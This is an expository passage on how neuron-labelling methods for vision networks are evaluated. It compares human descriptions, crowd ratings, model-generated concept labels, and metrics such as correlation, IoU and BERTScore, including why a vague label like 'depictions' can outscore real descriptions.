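A metric can only compare the vectors it is given. For the image classifier with 1,000 classes and 400 broader categories, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the second experiment but replaced the dataset's own concept labels with labels from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that Bouanani and colleagues also used. They kept the units, images and candidate labels the same.

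| Metric | Dataset labels | SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9399 | 0.7027 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.8759 | 0.6992 |
| AUPRC | 0.8839 | 0.7511 |

All three metrics became less reliable, and AUPRC replaced correlation as the best of them. The loss was much smaller with classes only, where correlation's score fell from 0.9998 to 0.9739. SigLIP's errors evidently did more harm when choosing between a broad label and a narrow one. In the final layer of the places classifier, correlation's score fell from 0.9693 to 0.8326.

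In the study of crowd ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters made errors in about 13% of their judgments of whether an image contained a concept. If one rater judged each of 10,000 images and made errors at random at that rate, a concept present in 10 of them would be correctly marked as present in about nine images and falsely marked as present in about 1,300. A perfect label for the unit would then have an IoU of less than 0.01.

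The search for a mask-based label chooses the formula with the highest IoU on a particular set of masks. In the earlier example with mugs and cups, "mug" was the best one-word label on the annotators' masks, but its IoU was only half as high on the segmentation model's masks. Human and model masks often lead to different concepts in the highest activation range, so scoring every label on human masks would tend to favour the labels that came from those masks. Switching to correlation wouldn't remove this advantage, because correlation would use the same masks to locate each concept.

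## Human descriptions and human raters as the standard

Researchers often use human judgment as the standard for a neuron's label. Some ask people to describe the neuron, then compare an automatic description with the human one. Others show people an existing label and ask how well it fits. Either approach works only if other people would have given much the same answer and the images shown are a fair sample of what activates the neuron.

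People can also agree on a wrong answer. Oikarinen and Weng show a channel in the first layer of a ResNet152 that probably responds to blue. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "underwater", and the people who described it for the MILAN project made the same mistake. If their descriptions were the standard, "underwater" would score higher than "blue".

### Three people per unit

The MILAN annotations can be used as the reference answers for judging other methods. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that three workers described each unit by looking at its 15 most activating images, with the regions where its activation was in its top 1% highlighted. Each worker had to write one sentence summarising everything inside those regions, whether they all showed the same thing or several different things. Workers took about 30 seconds per unit and earned eight cents. To qualify, they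 had to pick the best caption for two units from a network outside the collection.

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how well the three annotators agreed. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word in the other that has the most similar embedding, so "couch" and "sofa" count as close. The table shows the average agreement between annotators for four of the seven networks, and how well three kinds of automatic label agreed with the annotators.

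| Network | Between annotators | MILAN | Network Dissection | Compositional explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, places | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152, places | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Low agreement between annotators can come from wording alone. For one unit, the three workers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which nearly everyone would accept as the same answer. For another, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The first worker named objects, while the other two described a pattern. An automatic label of "whiskers" would therefore match only the first worker's description.

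MILAN's descriptions matched the annotators' more closely than the annotators' matched one another, even on networks left out of its training. This doesn't mean that it described the units better than people did, because MILAN was trained on tens of thousands of human descriptions and tends to write what a typical annotator would. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators, and used about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. The scores in the two columns may also have been combined differently, and a description scores higher when compared with the closest of three others than with all three.

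The near-zero scores for compositional explanations show how much the form of a label matters. A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" doesn't resemble anything a worker would write, even if it fits the unit well. In this test, the Network Dissection labels came from segmentation models and the compositional ones from ADE20K's human masks. The two methods also used different vocabularies, and only one produced formulas, so the scores don't by themselves show that model masks are better.

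Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and don't treat it as direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

### The same word for every unit

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tried to use the MILAN annotations to evaluate their method, Describe-and-Dissect. They chose 103 units at random from those they considered reliable in a ResNet152 object classifier. They counted a unit as reliable if the CLIP embeddings of at least two of its three descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.81.

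They then scored each method's labels against the annotations using three measures: cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings, cosine similarity between embeddings from mpnet (a sentence-embedding network), and BERTScore. For comparison, they also gave every unit the same label, "depictions".

| Label | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
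| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| One annotator compared with another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

On average, "depictions" beat all three methods on all three measures. It even beat the annotators on two of them, so a real person's description of the unit would typically have scored lower than a word that describes nothing in particular. (These BERTScores are evidently on a different scale from those of Hernandez and colleagues, and the two sets can't be compared.)

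The ranking of the real methods also depended on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect came first on CLIP similarity and BERTScore but last on mpnet similarity, where CLIP-Dissect came first.

#### Why vague text scores well

Suppose three people describe a unit so differently that the embeddings of their descriptions are at right angles, for example (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A label identical to the first description has a similarity of 1 with it and 0 with the other two, for an average of 0.33. A vague label might lie between the three, at (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Its similarity with each description is 0.58, so it has a higher average than the exact copy of the first description.

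This follows from how the average works. If $v$ is the label's embedding, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the embeddings of the descriptions, and all have length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v\cdot a_j = v\cdot \bar a,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the descriptions. The best possible label is the one that points in the same direction as the average, whether or not anybody would write it. If everyone writes nearly the same thing, the average is close to each description and an accurate label wins. The more people disagree, the further the average lies from what any of them wrote, and the more a vague label gains.

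Likewise, a constant label scores well across units if it's close to the average of all the descriptions in the collection, and workers describing pictures probably use many words related to "depictions". The formula doesn't apply directly to BERTScore, which isn't a single cosine similarity, but a word moderately close to many others can still get a higher score.

#### What the result says about the annotations

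Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the annotators, and conclude that the annotations are an unreliable standard for comparing methods. The evidence supports the slightly narrower conclusion that these annotations are unreliable when combined with these similarity measures, because a person who read the three descriptions of animal legs would not rate "depictions" above "legs".

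The result also comes from one network and about a hundred units. In the last of the four layers tested, Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher than "depictions" on CLIP similarity (0.7825 against 0.7820) and clearly higher on BERTScore (0.854 against 0.848). Later layers tend to respond to objects, which people may find easier to name consistently. On the other hand, Bai and colleagues had kept only units on which two annotators roughly agreed, so the full collection is probably noisier.

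Noisy human descriptions can be good enough to train on, because their errors partly cancel out over 60,000 of them. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with the class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with a random name there. MILAN, which was trained on the human descriptions, identified 300 units that seemed to respond to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the test pictures by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. When the researchers ignored MILAN's descriptions and chose units only by how little their removal hurt ordinary accuracy, the gain was less than one point.

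Vague labels are less useful in practice, though, and Bai and colleagues measured this without relying on descriptions written by people. They took the name of a class the network had never been trained on, found the unit whose description was closest to that name, and tested how well the unit's activation picked out images of the class. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three datasets, the average score was 0.59 to 0.65 with MILAN's descriptions and 0.70 to 0.74 with those from Describe-and-Dissect. They suspect that MILAN's descriptions are too generic to find the right unit because MILAN learned from noisy annotations.

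### Units whose names are known

The class names are the correct labels for the units in a classifier's final layer, so nobody has to describe those units. Oikarinen and Weng used these names to test CLIP-Dissect, and Bai and colleagues later ran the same kind of test. The table gives the average similarity between the automatic labels and the class names for a ResNet50 with 1,000 object classes.

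| Method | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, the 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

CLIP-Dissect chose exactly the right name for 95% of the units when its word list consisted of the class names. This is much easier than finding a name without a list, so Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN. Giving every unit the same word would be a useful baseline here too, because a label close to the average class name gets some credit whatever the unit detects.

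Comparing labels with class names can also reveal successes that a comparison with human descriptions would count as errors. Oikarinen and Weng probed the network with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no birds, and CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. The images that most activated two of the heron units showed dolphins and dinosaurs. People describing those images would have written about dolphins and dinosaurs, so "heron" would have scored badly against their descriptions.

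However, success in the final layer is weak evidence about hidden layers, because training forces each final unit, but not each hidden unit, to respond to one thing with a name. Two evaluators compared CLIP-Dissect's labels for randomly chosen hidden units with each unit's ten most activating images. They gave an average score of 0.655, where 1 means that a label fits most of the images and 0 means that it fits few. The average was above 0.8 in the first layer they examined but fell to 0.41 in one of the later layers of a ResNet18.

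CLIP-Dissect also makes different kinds of errors in the early layers than in the final layer. In the early layers, it labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. Testing it on final-layer units for zebras and herons can't reveal this weakness, because an object name is the correct label for those units. Oikarinen and Weng also used final-layer results to choose how CLIP-Dissect matches words with activations. The method they chose may be the best for units that detect whole objects but not for units that detect textures.

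These results suggest that the two settings can rank methods differently. CLIP-Dissect beats Describe-and-Dissect in the table above, even without the class names in its list, but Describe-and-Dissect clearly won when Bai and colleagues asked people to rate labels for hidden units of a ResNet50.

### Rating labels against the top images

In that study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the ten images that most activated a unit and four labels, one from each method. They rated how much they agreed that each label described most of the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then picked the best label.

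| Method | Rating, ResNet50 | Picked as best | Rating, ResNet18 | Picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how a bad label would score. In an earlier study with a similar scale, Oikarinen and Weng labeled some units with random words. Those labels averaged 2.61, though the average would have been close to 1 if raters had consistently rejected them. CLIP-Dissect's own labels averaged 3.57, only about one point higher.

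Carelessness probably explains part of this. Bai and colleagues discarded every response in which the worker picked a best label that wasn't among their highest-rated ones. About a quarter of the responses failed this test. The rest may still contain errors, since a careless worker can be consistent by luck.

The choice of images can also favour one method over another. Researchers can rank images by the average of a channel's activation map or by its highest value. Bai and colleagues used the average, as CLIP-Dissect does, and acknowledge that the highest value would probably have suited MILAN better. They also didn't mark the active regions in the images. Without those marks, a rater who sees a photograph of a dog on a sofa can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog or the sofa, and may accept either label. Bai and colleagues advise treating such comparisons with some scepticism.

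### Raters who accept "bird"

La Rosa and Gilpin asked people to rate labels computed from masks, including a direct comparison of human-mask and model-mask labels. The 100 participants saw a random selection of images with the unit's active regions in one activation range, and rated how many of the label's concepts had each of three qualities, from 1 (none) to 5 (all):

- **Alignment:** the concept appears in at least some of the active regions.
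- **Precision:** the concept is as specific as what the active regions show.
- **Relevance:** the concept seems useful for the network's task.

| Network and source of masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places classifier, people | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Places classifier, closed-vocabulary segmenter | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Places classifier, CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
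| Bird classifier, people (ADE20K photographs) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Bird classifier, closed-vocabulary segmenter | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird classifier, CAT-Seg with the open list | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the places classifier, participants rated the labels made from CAT-Seg's masks at least as highly as those made from human masks on all three qualities, which fits the two sets' similar IoU scores. They rated the closed-vocabulary segmenter's labels lower than the human-mask labels on alignment and precision. But participants saw different units for each method, so some of the differences in ratings could come from some units being easier to label than others.

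In the bird classifier, the closed-vocabulary segmenter labeled many units "bird". These labels averaged 3.22 on precision, close to the 3.27 for the detailed labels from the open list, though we would expect them to score much lower. They scored higher on alignment, which is less surprising because almost every active region in a photograph of a bird contains some of the bird.

La Rosa and Gilpin's explanation is that people without expert knowledge find it hard to penalise "bird", because the label is true of every picture and is the name most people would use. To mark it down as too general, a participant has to notice, for example, that all the active regions show a wing, and decide that "wing" is a better label.

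The task design probably contributed, because participants saw only regions where the unit was active and couldn't see the many birds that didn't activate it. Those birds are the main evidence against the label. Detection accuracy takes them into account, and it was about four times as high for the open list as for the closed-vocabulary labels, although participants saw almost no difference.

Relevance did separate them, with averages of 2.59 and 4.30. Participants understood that "bird" doesn't help to tell one bird species from another. But relevance measures whether a concept sounds useful for the task, and this can conflict with accuracy. If a unit in the bird classifier responds to water, "water" is the correct label but would probably get a low relevance rating. The name of a seabird might get a high rating even if the unit responded only to the sea behind the bird.

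### Asking about images instead of labels

In their study of crowd ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues show raters one image at a time and ask whether it contains the concept, rather than whether the label is good. They then calculate the correlation between the answers and the unit's activations on all the images, not only those that activate it most strongly. Ratings of top images measure only recall, which favours broad labels. Correlation also falls when many images of birds leave a supposed bird unit inactive, so raters don't have to judge whether "bird" is too general.

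There is good reason to look beyond the top images. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from different parts of the activation scale and found that CLIP-Dissect's labels usually fitted the top 0.1%, but images from the top 1% and top 5% were often only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fitted these wider samples better, perhaps because a dataset has many more red images than images of any one object.

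#### Choosing which images to show

Having three raters check every image would cost about $600 for one label of one unit. A small random sample is much cheaper but usually misses rare concepts. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. They first let SigLIP estimate whether each image contains the concept. The probability of showing image $x_i$ to raters is proportional to

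$$\left|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i+\varepsilon\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, both measured relative to their averages and divided by their standard deviations. The small constant $\varepsilon$ (0.001) is there to keep every image in play. Images that activate the unit strongly and also seem to contain the concept come up most often.

The correction weights each answer by the image's probability under random sampling divided by its actual probability. Suppose each of the 10 images with the concept has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn instead of 1 in 10,000. About 10% of the draws then show the concept, and each counts for 1/100, so the estimated share is the correct 0.1%. SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate less efficient but don't systematically favour a label.

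To test importance sampling, the researchers had nine workers label each of 300 images for five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". They also ran simulations with known answers. Importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach a similar error.

#### Combining unreliable answers

If three raters err independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate from about 13% to 4.6%. For a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 images, the vote would still wrongly mark about 460 images as containing it.

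Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, which takes into account how unlikely the concept was to begin with. If $R$ is the set of answers for an image and $c$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't, then

$$P(c=1\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid c=1)\,P(c=1)}{P(R\mid c=1)\,P(c=1)+P(R\mid c=0)\,P(c=0)}.$$

If the concept has a prior probability of 1% and two of three raters see it in an image, a majority vote counts it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 6%. If all three see it, the probability is 75%. Combining ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. Together with the sampling, it lowered the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

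Instead of using a prior of 1% for every image, the researchers can use SigLIP's estimate, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. They describe this version as a hybrid of human and model knowledge, and SigLIP's estimate can outweigh the raters' answers. If the estimate is very low and all three raters say that the image contains the concept, the resulting probability is 23%. That low probability would be right if the raters were careless, but the reference labels could also include SigLIP's errors, which could favor a method that learned its labels from SigLIP.

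The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which isn't always realistic. If most people mistake a wolf for a dog, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 13% error rate also comes from units with unambiguous concepts. For a label such as "similar patterns", people may disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

#### A different winner

When Oikarinen and colleagues compared popular labelling methods on two vision networks, Linear Explanations performed best overall. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and learns the weights from class labels or from SigLIP's estimates. It beat recent methods based on large language models, including Describe-and-Dissect, which people clearly preferred when they rated labels against the top ten images.

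The two results are compatible. Describe-and-Dissect builds its labels from a unit's most activating images, so it should do well when raters see only those. Linear Explanations can give a unit several concepts with different weights, which helps predict weaker activations. A weighted list might be less pleasant to read than a short phrase, but correlation doesn't measure readability.

### Recognising a pattern without naming it

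Some problems with human standards come from language, and researchers can avoid these by not asking for words. Psychophysics experiments with 481 participants tested whether people can recognise the visual pattern that a unit's images share, without having to name it. Oikarinen and colleagues cite another large study of this kind, in which raters saw the images that activated a unit most and least, but no description of the unit, and then predicted whether a further image would activate it strongly.

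For the earlier unit that responds to parallel slats on blinds, radiators and benches, one person might write "blinds" and another "stripes", and a text comparison would record a disagreement. Both could still pick out a picture of a bench as the one that belongs with the others. So could two people who describe another unit as "bird" and "sparrow" when shown a matching picture. Because people choose a picture, the word list and the measure of text similarity can't affect the result, and nobody can give a vague answer such as "depictions".

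If people can't recognise a pattern in what activates a particular unit, there may be no shared pattern for them to describe, and their descriptions would be a poor standard for judging automatic labels. Even when people do recognise a pattern, they can name it in incompatible ways.

Such a test also can't show whether "palm" or "thatch palm" is the correct label, because it doesn't involve labels. Participants may also succeed by using a different pattern from the one the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to blue and all its most activating images were taken underwater. A participant who looks for water will choose the right picture whenever the alternative is something like a forest. Only a harder choice, such as a blue car against a greenish underwater scene, would reveal that the participant and the unit respond to different things.
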